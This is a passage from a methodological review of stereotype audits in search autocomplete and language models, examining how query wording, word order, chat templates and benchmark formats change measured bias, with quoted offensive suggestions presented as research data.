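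Combining the engines' results, however, can distort comparisons between groups. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij collected stereotypes from the same three engines for *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*. They note that Google had turned off autocomplete for frequently targeted groups and that most of the offensive suggestions came from Yahoo. Their list has 713 stereotypes about professions and only 36 about religions. If Google blocks suggestions about a group and Yahoo doesn't, all the stereotypes listed for that group may come from Yahoo. The group could then look worse than one covered by both engines, even if Yahoo's suggestions about the two groups are equally harsh. Auditors can prevent this by comparing groups within each engine before combining the results.

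Rogers instead reran queries that had already produced offensive results. He found that Google did not moderate ageism or stereotypes about which gender does which job, and that it moderated more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages.

A collection of past failures is good for checking whether a company fixes the problems that people report. It is less useful for estimating how often an ordinary query returns a stereotype, because Google has had the chance and the motive to fix these queries. The original researchers and journalists also chose different wordings for different groups, so the set does not test every group with the same wordings. The comparison between languages has a similar weakness, since translating a query changes its grammar and group label as well as its language. Weaker filters outside English still seem the most natural explanation for the differences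 between languages.

*Trapped in the search box* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used toxicity scores to compare suggestions from Google, Bing and the Chinese search engine Baidu. Ha and colleagues summarise the result as disparities by gender, race and sexual orientation. The group labels could account for part of these disparities, since toxicity classifiers can react to a group's name alone. The disparities are also between groups, so they give little evidence of how the wording of the queries affected the scores.

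### The same question in two word orders

Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest test of wording in search, although their main aim in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* was to study how the two companies moderate stereotypes. In November 2023 they collected suggestions for 146 social groups in eight categories, such as nationality, religion and age. They used the English template "Why are [group] so" for Google and two Chinese translations of it, one formal and one conversational, for Baidu.

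Both Chinese versions ask the same question using the same words. The difference is in the order:

| Version | Word-for-word order | Suggestions from Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Why [group] so… | 1,179 |
| Conversational | [Group] why so… | 1,176 |

The formal and conversational versions produced almost the same number of suggestions, but only 579 of the 1,776 different suggestions, about a third, appeared with both. Another 600 appeared only with the formal version and 597 only with the conversational one. An auditor who compared only the totals would have concluded that the wording made no difference.

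Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because Liu and colleagues got the same results when they queried Baidu through internet addresses in China, Italy and Singapore. A more likely reason is that autocomplete works from the beginning of what the user types. A query that begins with "why" may bring up other popular "why" questions, while one that begins with the group may bring up other searches about that group. Liu and colleagues left the explanation for future work.

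They also don't explain how they decided that two suggestions were the same. If they compared the exact text, "Why are old people so stubborn" in the formal order and the same question in the conversational order would count as two different suggestions, and the overlap in meaning would be larger than 579. Someone repeating the test should count matches both by exact text and by meaning.

The test shows that the wording changed the suggestions, but not whether it made them harsher or milder, because Liu and colleagues merged the two lists before measuring sentiment. They also did not report the overlap for each group, so word order may matter a great deal for some groups and hardly at all for others. That would be the most important thing to know when comparing groups, and their published data may be enough to check it.

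#### Suggestions that leave the query behind

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the suggestions matched the query. On Google, 389 of 734 suggestions (53%) did not, and on Baidu, 685 of 1,659 (41%) did not. Some changed the question entirely. For example, "Why are schoolgirls so…" became a question about why American universities have more female students. Others kept the question but changed the group, as when the same query became "Why are teenagers so depressed?" On Google, most mismatches involved the group.

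Search suggestions can name a different group from the one in the query, which is a serious problem for template audits because the auditor controls only the query. If the auditor records "Why are teenagers so depressed?" under schoolgirls, the audit attributes a stereotype about teenagers to schoolgirls. Some mismatches are less serious because the suggestion only replaces the group's name with a synonym, and Liu and colleagues counted those suggestions too.

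Moderation may cause some of the mismatches, since a search engine can replace a sensitive question with a different one. Google returned nothing for any of the seven groups in the sexual orientation category. Baidu returned suggestions for five of them, but none kept to the query. For example, "Why are bisexual people so…" became "Why can't we talk about bisexuality?" Liu and colleagues caution that such changes may also reflect what users usually search for. Counting only empty results would make Baidu look much more permissive on this topic than it was.

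After removing the mismatches, Liu and colleagues had 345 suggestions from Google and 974 from Baidu. They used GPT-4 to classify each full question as positive, neutral or negative. More than half of the questions were negative in every category with usable results, except for nationality on Google. The negative share was highest for age and gender. Google's suggestions for millennials included "soft", "lonely" and "difficult to work with", and Baidu's for old people included "stubborn" and "selfish".

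These rates are hard to interpret without a control. Baker and Potts found that even "people" attracted many negative questions, and "Why are [group] so" invites complaints. Rates above half might therefore be normal for this template, whatever the group. The high rates of negative suggestions for age and gender are consistent with Leidinger and Rogers's finding that search engines moderate those categories least. Baidu had more negative suggestions than Google in most categories, but the difference could come from the company, the language or the number of templates.

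### Verbs and sentence forms on YouTube

Ha and colleagues used the most varied set of wordings in their audit of YouTube, published in *New Media & Society* in 2025. Their queries included both questions and statements and used six verbs (is, are, does, do, can and should). They wrote 84 queries for each of four racial groups, 336 in total, and collected the suggestions in July and August 2023.

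They ran the whole set three times in each of five US states and combined the results, which gave 534 suggestions. Many had nothing to do with race, often because "black" or "white" referred to a colour. Removing these left 301, and counting repeated suggestions only once left 241. A further 24 didn't fit any theme, so the final analysis covered 217.

YouTube returned relevant suggestions for 36 of the 84 queries about white people and 35 of those about Black people, but only 17 about Asian people and 7 about Hispanic people. Ha and colleagues suggest that the label may partly explain the low count for Hispanic people, because people may say "Latino" or "Mexican" more often than "Hispanic".

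They sorted the suggestions into 13 subcategories after looking at about ten of the top videos for each one:

| Subcategory | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal hygiene | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Skin tone | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Talent | 34 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Financial ability | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Intellectual ability | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cultural heritage | 35 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Ethnic humour | 6 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
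| Language | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Relationships | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Diversity and inclusion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Racial justice | 8 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggression | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Inappropriate behaviour | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 98 | 87 | 28 | 4 |

Ha and colleagues conclude that YouTube's search suggestions repeat old stereotypes of Black people as poor, ignorant or criminal. Negative suggestions about White people were less common and mostly about being bad at sport or dancing. The audit also found suggestions that push back against racism, such as "can't keep a black man down", a line from a 2Pac song about police brutality.

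#### What "can" and "should" brought up

Ha and colleagues did not publish totals for each verb or sentence form, but their supplement lists the queries behind many of the suggestions they quote. These examples show a pattern that is not visible in the table.

Questions with "can" mostly produced suggestions about what a person may do or become, such as "can a white person wear a kimono", "can a black person become a kpop idol" and "can a black man be captain america". Statements with "can" often produced suggestions that negated the typed phrase. "Black men can" returned "black man can't dance" and "black man can't play basketball", and "White men can" returned "white men can't jump". At least 16 of the quoted suggestions changed "can" to "can't" or "cannot", 13 of them about Black people and 3 about white people. A few stayed positive, such as "black people can dance to anything".

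Sentence form affects two of the most damaging results in the table. Black people were the only group with suggestions about financial ability and inappropriate behaviour, with four in each subcategory. Ha and colleagues quote three from each, including "black man cannot own g wagon" (an expensive Mercedes) and "black people can't hear smoke detectors". All six came from "can" statements. An audit that used only questions would probably have missed most of the suggestions in both subcategories.

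Queries with "should" led more often to advice. Of the five hygiene suggestions that Ha and colleagues quote, four contain "should", including "should a black man shave everyday" and "how often should a black woman wash her hair", and the fifth is "do black people get lice". Without the "should" queries, the hygiene category might have almost disappeared.

The wording can't explain everything, because the queries about white people used the same patterns. "White people can" led to a suggestion about dancing, and Ha and colleagues found none about white people lacking money. The "can" statements brought up supposed failings for both groups, but the failings were different. To measure the difference, an auditor would need to compare all the "can" statements for one group with all those for the other.

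#### The influence of videos

YouTube's suggestions also seem to draw on the titles and content of its videos. For example, "White men can't jump" is the title of a 1992 film. Of the 28 suggestions about Asian people, 17 were ethnic humour, and most of these led to videos by one comedian, Steven He. The query "An Asian is" returned "when an asian is bad at maths" and "when an asian is president", both of which led to his videos. One popular performer can therefore shape many of the results for a group, and a more general template would not necessarily reduce that influence.

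Videos can also change what a suggestion means. Ha and colleagues filed "black woman can't buy a dress" under financial ability, because it appears to say that Black women are poor. But the top video shows staff in a bridal shop treating a Black customer worse than a white one, so "can't" there means something closer to "isn't allowed to". An auditor who scored only the text would miss this, although many users will also see only the text.

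YouTube's suggestions sometimes had little to do with the verb in the query. The query "Does a White man" returned "that is a white man's luxury", and "A Hispanic should" returned "all latino accents". Ha and colleagues think the system matches keywords more loosely than the patterns suggest. The sentence form didn't always matter either. "Should a Black man" and "A Black man should" both returned "how often should a black man wash his hair".

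The published results can't isolate the effect of sentence form. Ha and colleagues removed repeated suggestions, as Baker and Potts, Roy and Ayalon, and Al-Abbas and colleagues had done, so they counted the one about hair only once. This makes sense for listing stereotypes, but it discards the evidence that two wordings produced the same suggestion. The supplement gives the number of productive queries for each group but not for each pattern, and it identifies the original query only for quoted suggestions that did not contain it. With the query behind each of the 301 suggestions, a researcher could count how often questions and statements produced the same suggestion, and check whether "can" turned into "can't" more often for Black people than for white people.

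## Search-style questions put to language models

In 2021, researchers began testing language models with the questions they had used on search engines, changing the wording little. A search engine often shows nothing for a sensitive query, while a model can continue almost any sentence about any group. Some models also let researchers see the probability of every possible completion. However, researchers had to deal with refusals and with the hidden formatting around a chatbot's input.

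The models in these studies are now several generations old, so their scores are outdated. The designs are still worth knowing because later audits copied them.

### Hiding the adjective from a masked model

Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij first collected roughly 2,000 attributes from search engines, using five templates such as "Why are [group] so…". They then gave the same sentences to nine models that can fill in a hidden word, including versions of BERT. They replaced the attribute with a gap, as in "Why are Asian parents so [hidden word]?", and took the 200 most probable words.

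The most probable words are not always the most stereotypical, because some adjectives are common after "so" whoever the sentence is about. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij therefore reordered the 200 words by a typicality score:

typicality = log(P_post / P_prior)

P_post is the probability of a word when the sentence names the group, and P_prior is its probability when the group's name is hidden too. Naming the group makes the word more likely if the score is above 0 and less likely if it is below 0.

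Here is an invented example for "Why are older women so…", using natural logarithms:

| Word | P_post | P_prior | P_post / P_prior | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tired | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| lonely | 0.02 | 0.005 | 4 | 1.39 |
| frail | 0.0004 | 0.00002 | 20 | 3.00 |

"Tired" has the highest probability but the lowest typicality, because the model predicts it even more often when no group is named. "Frail" has the highest typicality, although "lonely" is 50 times as probable. A high typicality score therefore shows that a word is distinctive of a group, whether or not the model would often produce it.

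The score cancels a template's effect on a word's probability if the effect is the same with and without the group's name, but not if it is stronger for one group. For example, if adding "always" to the template doubles the probability of "lonely" in both cases, the ratio is still 4 (0.04 / 0.01). If "always" doubles the probability only when the sentence names older women, the ratio rises to 8 (0.04 / 0.005).

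Dividing by P_prior also has no effect when an auditor compares the same word for two groups, although it helps to rank words within a group. If P_prior for "lonely" is 0.005 and P_post is 0.02 for older women and 0.01 for older men, their scores are log 4 and log 2. The difference is log 2, which the auditor could also get from log(0.02 / 0.01) without P_prior.

Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij used the reordered lists to count how many of the search engines' attributes each model reproduced. Most models did best on stereotypes about countries. The search data and the test came from the same templates, so a match shows that a model completes this kind of question as a search engine does, but the model might not produce the same stereotype in a different sentence.

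An audit's results apply only to the model version tested, because completions differed greatly between models and changed with further training. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij used a dictionary of emotional words to identify which emotions, such as anger or fear, each model's completions expressed about each group. The highest correlation between two models was 0.44, and the small and large versions of the same model showed little or no correlation. After further training on a few thousand articles from either Fox News or Breitbart, a model associated Black women with "violent". Training on the other three outlets did not produce this association.

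### Similar words, but not necessarily similar gaps

*Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* also claims that the predictions are robust to the choice of template. As evidence, it reports that for each group, five lists of 200 predicted words contained only about 300 to 350 different words out of 1,000.

The five lists contain 325 different words. Identical lists would have contained 200, and lists with nothing in common would have contained 1,000, so the lists clearly overlap. On average, each word appears in about three of the five lists (1,000 / 325). Based on this total alone, anywhere from none to about 170 words could appear in all five.

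This overlap was a sensible check for the emotion scores, which count each different word once, wherever it ranks. An auditor comparing groups also needs to know whether the rankings and the gaps between groups stay the same. In this invented example, they don't:

| Template | P("lonely"), older women | P("lonely"), older men |
|---|---|---|
| Why are [group] so… | 0.02 (3rd in the list) | 0.01 (8th) |
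| Why are all [group] so… | 0.01 (8th) | 0.02 (3rd) |

Older women look lonelier with one template, and older men with the other. Counting the words that differ between lists would miss this reversal, because "lonely" is among the top 200 words in all four lists.

To test for this, a researcher could correlate the rankings from each pair of templates and calculate the gap between groups separately for each template. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij published their code and data, so this should be possible. Even perfect agreement between the templates would not show that the results hold for more open questions, such as "Can older women…".

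### GPT-3 compared with Google

DisinfoLab's *Evaluating Identity Bias in GPT-3 and Google Search Autocompletion* (2022) directly compares a language model with a search engine. DisinfoLab, a research group at the American university William & Mary, wrote 265 prompts and ran them on both systems. The prompts included questions, such as "Why are black people" and "Do Atheists", and statements, such as "Women should" and "Pansexuals can".

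The group collected 1,645 completions from each system. Two analysts independently labelled every completion as positive, neutral or mixed, negative, or incoherent, and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-3's completions were negative more often in every category:

| Category | Completions per system | GPT-3, negative | Google, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 363 | 55.37% | 41.87% |
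| Sexuality | 137 | 60.58% | 45.26% |
| Race, ethnicity and nationality | 585 | 43.59% | 32.82% |
| Religion | 560 | 32.50% | 16.07% |
| All | 1,645 | 43.83% | 30.15% |

The mix of categories doesn't explain the gap. If each category had counted equally, the rates would still have differed by 14 percentage points, at about 48% for GPT-3 and 34% for Google. Google's filters probably explain part of the gap, because GPT-3 warned users about sensitive text but did not block it. The comparison may even understate the gap, since DisinfoLab left out prompts that Google would not complete.

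#### When a compliment counts as negative

DisinfoLab defined "negative" unusually broadly in this study, to include any completion that promoted a stereotype, even a favourable one, or suggested that groups differ by nature. "Why are Asians so good at math?" supports Asian people but also stereotypes them, so the analysts could label such a completion mixed or negative, depending on which way it leaned.

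There is a good case for this rule, since even praise may encourage essentialism, but it makes the rates hard to compare with those from a sentiment classifier, which would probably score "good at math" as positive. Hand-labelling avoided two mistakes made by an automatic sentiment tool that DisinfoLab tried, which rated "Why do Asians eat dog" as neutral and "How many Russians died in ww2?" as negative.

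The rule also makes the score depend on the template. Almost any adjective after "Why are older women so…" attributes a trait to the group, so even "wise" could count as negative. "Can older women…" more often leads to questions about laws or rules, which DisinfoLab counted as neutral. The 43.83% therefore depends partly on how many prompts of each kind the set contained.

GPT-3 and Google received the same prompts, so this matters less for comparing them than for comparing groups. For example, 92.5% of GPT-3's completions about asexual people were negative. Readers would need the results for each opening to judge whether that figure reflects the group or the questions, but DisinfoLab did not break the results down by question and statement.

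### Questions for chatbots

In *Stereotypes in ChatGPT*, Busker, Choenni and Bargh (2023) applied the method to a chatbot, asking ChatGPT to fill the gap in about 2,300 sentences in six formats, including both questions and statements. (This is S. Choenni, not Rochelle Choenni, who co-wrote the study of masked models.) *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts* (Nakanishi, Sano and colleagues, 2025) reports that those completions were positive in tone for religious groups and negative for political ones, and that questions drew a more negative tone than statements.

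Leidinger and Rogers ran a larger test in 2024. They combined twelve question openings, inspired by Baker and Potts's audit of Google, with more than 170 groups and gave the resulting prompts to seven open models. They measured refusals, toxicity, sentiment and regard. For toxicity they chose a classifier trained on implicit hate, since a stereotype can be insulting without containing a rude word.

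With each model's usual formatting, toxic completions were rare except from Falcon. It produced 162 of the 188 toxic responses, so the overall ranking of groups by toxicity mostly describes one model. Leidinger and Rogers report that questions about peoples and ethnicities drew the most toxic responses (75), followed by nationalities (30), gender (17) and sexual orientation (14), and these figures match Falcon's counts.

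The categories also contained different numbers of questions. Falcon gave 75 toxic responses to about 600 questions about peoples and ethnicities (12.5%), 14 to 120 questions about sexual orientation (11.7%), and 30 to 564 questions about nationalities (5.3%). Sexual orientation ranks fourth by number of toxic responses but a close second by rate.

Leidinger and Rogers found this surprising, because search engines moderate ethnicity and sexual orientation heavily. Models did refuse questions in these two categories more often than in others, though some group labels triggered refusals and similar labels did not. Religion, which search engines also moderate heavily, had the lowest refusal rate across the models.

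The results are broken down by model, group and safety instruction, but not by question opening. Readers therefore can't tell whether "Why are [group]…" led to more toxic completions than "How should [group]…", even though the twelve openings would suit that comparison.

### Removing the chat template

The largest differences in the study came from the text around the question. Leidinger and Rogers ran the questions once with each model's chat template and once without it, in which case the model continued the text.

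The table shows the results without any added safety instruction. Each run had 2,088 responses per model. The sentiment score runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more positive text:

| Model | Refused, with template | Toxic, with template | Toxic, without | Sentiment, with template | Sentiment, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 72% | 1 | 136 | 91 | 47 |
| Mistral | 62% | 6 | 148 | 83 | 48 |
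| Qwen1.5 | 40% | 1 | 106 | 89 | 58 |
| Zephyr | 18% | 6 | 146 | 85 | 52 |
| Sailor | 8% | 12 | 148 | 88 | 43 |
| Starling | 7% | 0 | 155 | 91 | 49 |
| Falcon | 0% | 162 | 90 | 48 | 51 |

On the same questions, Starling gave the fewest toxic responses of the seven models with the chat template and the most without it, so an auditor could have called it either the safest or the least safe.

Both models' completions became more toxic, and fewer refusals can't explain the increase. The toxicity counts leave out refusals, so Llama-2's single toxic response with the template came from the roughly 590 questions it did not refuse. At that rate, completing all 2,088 questions would have produced about four toxic responses, far fewer than the 136 it produced. Starling refused only 7% of the questions to begin with.

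Even after this increase, the classifier labelled only about 7% of Llama-2's and Starling's responses without the template as toxic. Sentiment changed more broadly, with average scores falling by more than 30 points for all six models that normally use a chat template.

Falcon is an exception that the paper does not explain. Leidinger and Rogers write that toxicity rose for all models, but Falcon's count of toxic responses fell from 162 to 90. Falcon's developers had not trained it with a chat template, so it had none in either run, and the two counts should have been about the same. Each question got only one randomly sampled response, but chance alone would rarely change the count by more than about 30. With the safety instruction added, Falcon's two runs produced 222 and 221 toxic responses. Something else may have differed between the runs without the instruction. The exact size of the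 other models' changes is therefore less certain, but such large changes in the same direction across six models are still strong evidence that the template mattered.

The safety instruction was a system prompt, a hidden message placed before the user's, that told the model to avoid harmful or prejudiced content and to promote fairness. With the chat template, it raised Llama-2's refusal rate from 72% to 99% but lowered Mistral's from 62% to 45%. Toxic responses from Sailor, a model for South-East Asian languages, rose from 12 to 60. Without the chat template, the instruction increased the number of toxic responses from every model except Mistral. Perhaps the models treated the instruction as text to continue, so words such as "harmful" and "prejudiced" influenced what came next.

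The format around a question can therefore matter as much as the question itself. A comparison of a search engine with a chatbot, or of last year's chatbot with this year's, needs to keep the format fixed as carefully as the wording. Auditors can use the chat template to learn what an ordinary user would probably see, and plain continuation to learn what the model can produce when its chat training has less influence.

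### Chinese and Japanese versions

Liu, Bono and Pierri (2024), in *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies*, put the same questions about 240 groups to Baidu's search engine and two commercial chatbots, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie. Their templates were Chinese versions of "Why are [group] so…", "Why are [group] always so…" and "Why are all [group] so…", each in two word orders. For the average group, 36% of the search engine's completions were negative, compared with 33% for Qwen and 11% for Ernie.

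Baidu and Qwen had similar averages, but they were often negative about different groups. The correlation between their negative rates across groups was only 0.28.

Liu, Bono and Pierri told the chatbots that they were sentence completion assistants and asked for ten completions per question. Refusals or added disclaimers led them to discard only 9 of 1,440 queries to Qwen and 14 of 1,440 to Ernie. All 23 used "Why are all [group] so…", the template with the most sweeping assumption. The version of Qwen that Leidinger and Rogers tested refused 40% of their questions. The two studies used different versions, languages and questions, so the gap can't be attributed to the instruction alone, but asking for completions probably made refusals less common.

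The instruction also affects how to interpret the number of completions. A search engine returns as many suggestions as it has, whereas a chatbot told to give ten will usually give ten. A long list from a chatbot is therefore not evidence that it has unusually many stereotypes about a group.

Liu, Bono and Pierri could not calculate typicality scores because the companies did not give access to the models' word probabilities. Instead, they measured the share of each chatbot's completions that also appeared in Baidu's suggestions, which was a little over a quarter for each. This is a looser test, since a word can match without being distinctive of the group.

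Nakanishi and colleagues made a Japanese version with 301 groups and twelve templates. Three templates were statements, such as "[Group] are so…", and three turned those statements into "why" questions. The other six asked for an opinion, for example "Say something bad about [group]". They tested Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp, which Japanese researchers developed. Across all templates, Qwen refused 29.3% of the prompts, Gemma 12.2% and LLM-jp 0.3%.

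Gemma and Qwen refused the questions more often than the statements. When they did answer, the questions produced more toxic and more negative text than the statements, as with LLM-jp. An auditor could therefore judge the "why" questions safer or less safe than the statements, depending on whether they looked only at refusals or only at the remaining completions.

The toxicity and sentiment scores also differed by gender in opposite directions. In all three models, completions about female groups were more toxic than those about male groups, but completions about male groups had a more negative tone. One reason may be that Nakanishi and colleagues scored the two measures differently. They requested ten completions per prompt and used the most toxic one as the toxicity score, but based sentiment on the balance of all ten. A prompt that produced one insult and nine compliments would get both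 a high toxicity score and a positive sentiment score.

### Newer models

Nakanishi and colleagues used models available in December 2024. No published study appears to have repeated these search-style query sets on models released in 2025 or 2026. The old results can't show how newer models would respond, because both the models and their safety training have changed.

Studies of stereotypes in newer models have used different tasks. In *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, Nicolas and Caliskan asked ChatGPT 4.5 and three older models for the characteristics associated with 87 social categories. They found that the answers helped predict how the models portrayed the same groups in stories, which the search-style studies did not test.

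*StereoTales* (2026) used stories written by models instead of search-style questions. The researchers looked for characteristics that models combined unusually often, such as basic education and conservative politics, and asked people how harmful the associations were. This method can find stereotypes without suggesting them in the question. But the model chooses much of a story's wording, so an auditor has less control than with a pair of queries that differ only in the group's name.

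## Changing the wording while the group stays fixed: controlled experiments on models

The most direct way to measure the effect of wording is to reword one template, run both versions on the same model and compare the results. Researchers usually look for a rewording that should preserve the template's meaning. For example, they might change "The situation makes her feel angry" to "She is feeling angry due to the situation".

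A rewording can change a model's answers without changing the gap between two groups, and it can change the gap without changing which of two models looks more biased. In this invented example, an auditor counts the unfavourable completions that two models produce about older women and older men:

| Model | Wording | Unfavourable, older women | Unfavourable, older men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
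| A | First | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| A | Second | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| B | First | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| B | Second | 35% | 20% | 15 points |

The second wording makes model A's output harsher about both groups, but the gap between them stays at 10 points. Model B's gap triples, so B looks fairer than A with the first wording and less fair with the second. An auditor who only wants to compare groups can ignore the change in A, but not the change in B.

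### The first tests

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took templates that other researchers had published for four language tasks and reworded them by hand. They changed the tense, swapped active for passive voice, replaced words with synonyms or added a phrase. A small group of specialists voted on which rewordings to keep. Seshadri and colleagues then ran the original and reworded templates on RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT.

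In the first task, the model estimated how likely a sentence was to be positive. The sentences came in pairs that differed only in a gendered phrase, such as "my son" and "my daughter". For each template, a statistical test of the average difference within pairs had three possible results: men scored higher, women scored higher, or there was no significant difference. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 gave a different result from the original template.

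Twelve of the 13 moved between "men score higher" and "no significant difference", and only one moved from "men score higher" to "women score higher". A result near the significance threshold can cross it after a tiny change, so the 13 don't show that a third of the rewordings changed the gap much. Still, an auditor who used only one template could easily have published a different verdict.

The second task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For pairs such as "A doctor bought a bagel" and "A man bought a bagel", the right answer is always neutral, because the first sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender. Seshadri and colleagues subtracted the share of neutral answers for male words from the share for female words, so 0 means equal treatment. The original template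 gave −0.114, or 11.4 percentage points fewer neutral answers for female words. Putting the first sentence in the passive ("A bagel was bought by a doctor") reversed the gap and widened it to 0.175, or 17.5 points more neutral answers for female words.

The average gap across the three rewordings was only 0.028, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancelled out. An auditor who reported just that average would have concluded that the model treated men and women almost equally.

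The third task was detecting toxic text. A detector can wrongly flag a harmless sentence or miss a toxic one. For each kind of mistake, the researchers added up the gaps between the error rate for each identity term, such as a religion or sexual orientation, and the overall rate. Rewording the templates made the detector look fairer on false alarms, where the total gap fell from 7.69 to 5.78, but less fair on missed toxic sentences, where it rose from 1.22 to 2.77.

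The largest changes came in the fourth task, where the model filled in a hidden word in "[Person] is [trait]". For each trait, the researchers checked whether the model linked it more strongly to a male word or a female one. They first corrected for the model's general tendency to predict that word, much as the typicality score does. The result is the percentage of traits that the model linked more strongly to men:

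| Template | Positive traits linked to men | Negative traits linked to men | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| [Person] is [trait] | 21.74% | 21.10% | 0.64 points |
| [Person] was [trait] | 66.52% | 70.96% | −4.44 points |
| [Person] can be described as [trait] | 6.09% | 2.74% | 3.35 points |

The model linked most traits to women with "is" and to men with "was", but positive and negative traits shifted in the same direction. The last column measures how much more favourably the model describes men than women, and it stays within five points of zero. The wording mostly changed which gender the model predicted, and had a much smaller effect on how favourably it described either one.

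Changing "is" to "was" may also change a sentence's meaning. "She was kind" can suggest that she has died or changed, so a model might be right to treat it differently from "She is kind".

#### Benchmarks and measures that disagree

Seshadri and colleagues used one type of model, so they couldn't test whether rewording changes how models rank against each other. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) tested this on two benchmarks, which are fixed test sets for comparing models. One of them, Winogender, tests how a model interprets pronouns. For example, an engineer informs a client that "he" or "she" will have to make payments on time, and the model decides whom the pronoun refers to. The bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the answer changes with the pronoun's gender.

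Selvam and colleagues added details unrelated to gender, such as "who just returned from the beach", to test sentences. On the original sentences, SpanBERT looked less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA. It looked more biased than UnifiedQA when the extra clause followed the second person mentioned, or when an adjective came before the occupation.

The other benchmark used the same kind of inference sentences as the bagel example. Changing "bought" to "did not buy" in both sentences leaves "neutral" as the right answer, but it cut one model's bias score from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its ranking relative to a version of RoBERTa. A change that lowered one model's score could raise another's, so auditors cannot apply one standard correction to all models.

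The choice of occupations can reorder models too. Selvam and colleagues also kept the templates fixed and drew 100 random samples, each containing a tenth of the occupations. The scores of three models overlapped so much that their order often depended on which occupations were in the sample. A new ranking after a rewording may therefore partly reflect how close the models' scores were to begin with.

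An earlier survey, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), found similar disagreement between measures of bias in models such as BERT. Many of the measures were incompatible, and their results depended heavily on the templates, the words used to fill them, and the method of extracting the model's internal representation of a sentence.

Two bias measures can give different results even with identical templates. Delobelle and colleagues describe one that counts how many of a model's three most likely words differ between genders. Another compares probabilities. If a model predicts the same three words for men and women but gives them very different probabilities, the first measure will show no bias and the second may show a lot.

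### Single answers and the need to repeat a question

The models in those early tests are now several generations old. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They showed each model 200 statements expressing stereotypes and asked whether it agreed, using five wordings with the same meaning, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The model had to answer yes or no and give a one-sentence reason.

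Testing eight models on 200 statements gave 1,600 model-statement pairs. In 274 of them (17.1%), the model's answer changed at least once across the five questions.

That figure doesn't show how often the wording was responsible, because a model can also give different answers to the same question. Gan and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes the software choose the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random. Answers can still vary, probably because of small rounding differences in how a company's servers process requests. To measure this, the researchers asked the identical question three times for 40 statements per model, or 320 pairs. The answer changed in 20 pairs (6.3%).

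Comparing 17.1% with 6.3% would still be unfair, because five questions give an answer more chances to change than three do. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 90% of calls, whatever the wording. The chance that it gives the same answer every time is:

- for three calls, 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, so the answer changes in 27% of cases
- for five calls, 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ = 0.59, so the answer changes in 41% of cases

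In this invented example the wording has no effect at all, yet five wordings would appear less stable than three repeated calls.

Gan and colleagues therefore took all ten possible sets of three wordings from the five. On average, the answer changed in 10.5% of the 320 pairs, compared with 6.3% for three identical calls. So about three-fifths of the instability that an auditor would have blamed on wording also appeared when the wording stayed the same. The wording seems to have added about four percentage points.

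Even that four-point difference is uncertain. When Gan and colleagues treated the 320 pairs as independent, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.97 to 7.47 points. But each model supplied 40 of the pairs, and a model that is unstable on one statement may be unstable on others. When they allowed for this, the interval widened to between −0.53 and 8.97 points, which includes zero. The results also varied widely between models, and one model's answers changed more often with identical questions than with reworded ones.

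The wording had a clearer effect on each model's overall score, the percentage of statements it agreed with. Across the five wordings, this score varied by 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B, 14 points for LLaMA-3 70B, and amounts in between for the other models. Gan and colleagues don't give a comparable range for repeated calls. But two identical calls disagreed only about 4% of the time on average, so repetition alone would rarely move a typical model's score by more than about 4 points.

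Leidinger and Rogers collected only one response per question when they tested language models, so their results can't show whether responses differ more between two question openings than between two runs of the same opening.

### Gaps between groups

An unstable answer matters most to an auditor if it changes the gap between groups. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) measured one kind of gap with BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In one scene, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. Some versions give no clue, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Others state who was taking the notes.

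For the versions with a clue, the bias score is the model's accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the right answer goes against it. A score of 20 means the model was right 20 percentage points more often when the secretary was the woman.

Hida and colleagues kept the scenes and questions the same. They changed only the instruction at the top and whether the answer letters were capitals, which gave nine formats. They tested 12 models from the Llama 2, OPT, MPT and Falcon families. Each model's highest and lowest bias scores differed by about 13 to 34 points. Random sampling can't explain these differences, because they always took the most probable answer.

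Showing the models four worked examples first usually narrowed the range. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it fell from 34.1 to 7.5 points, which is still large given the model's average bias score of about 9 in that setting. But for the 7-billion-parameter version, the range grew from 12.7 to 16.7 points.

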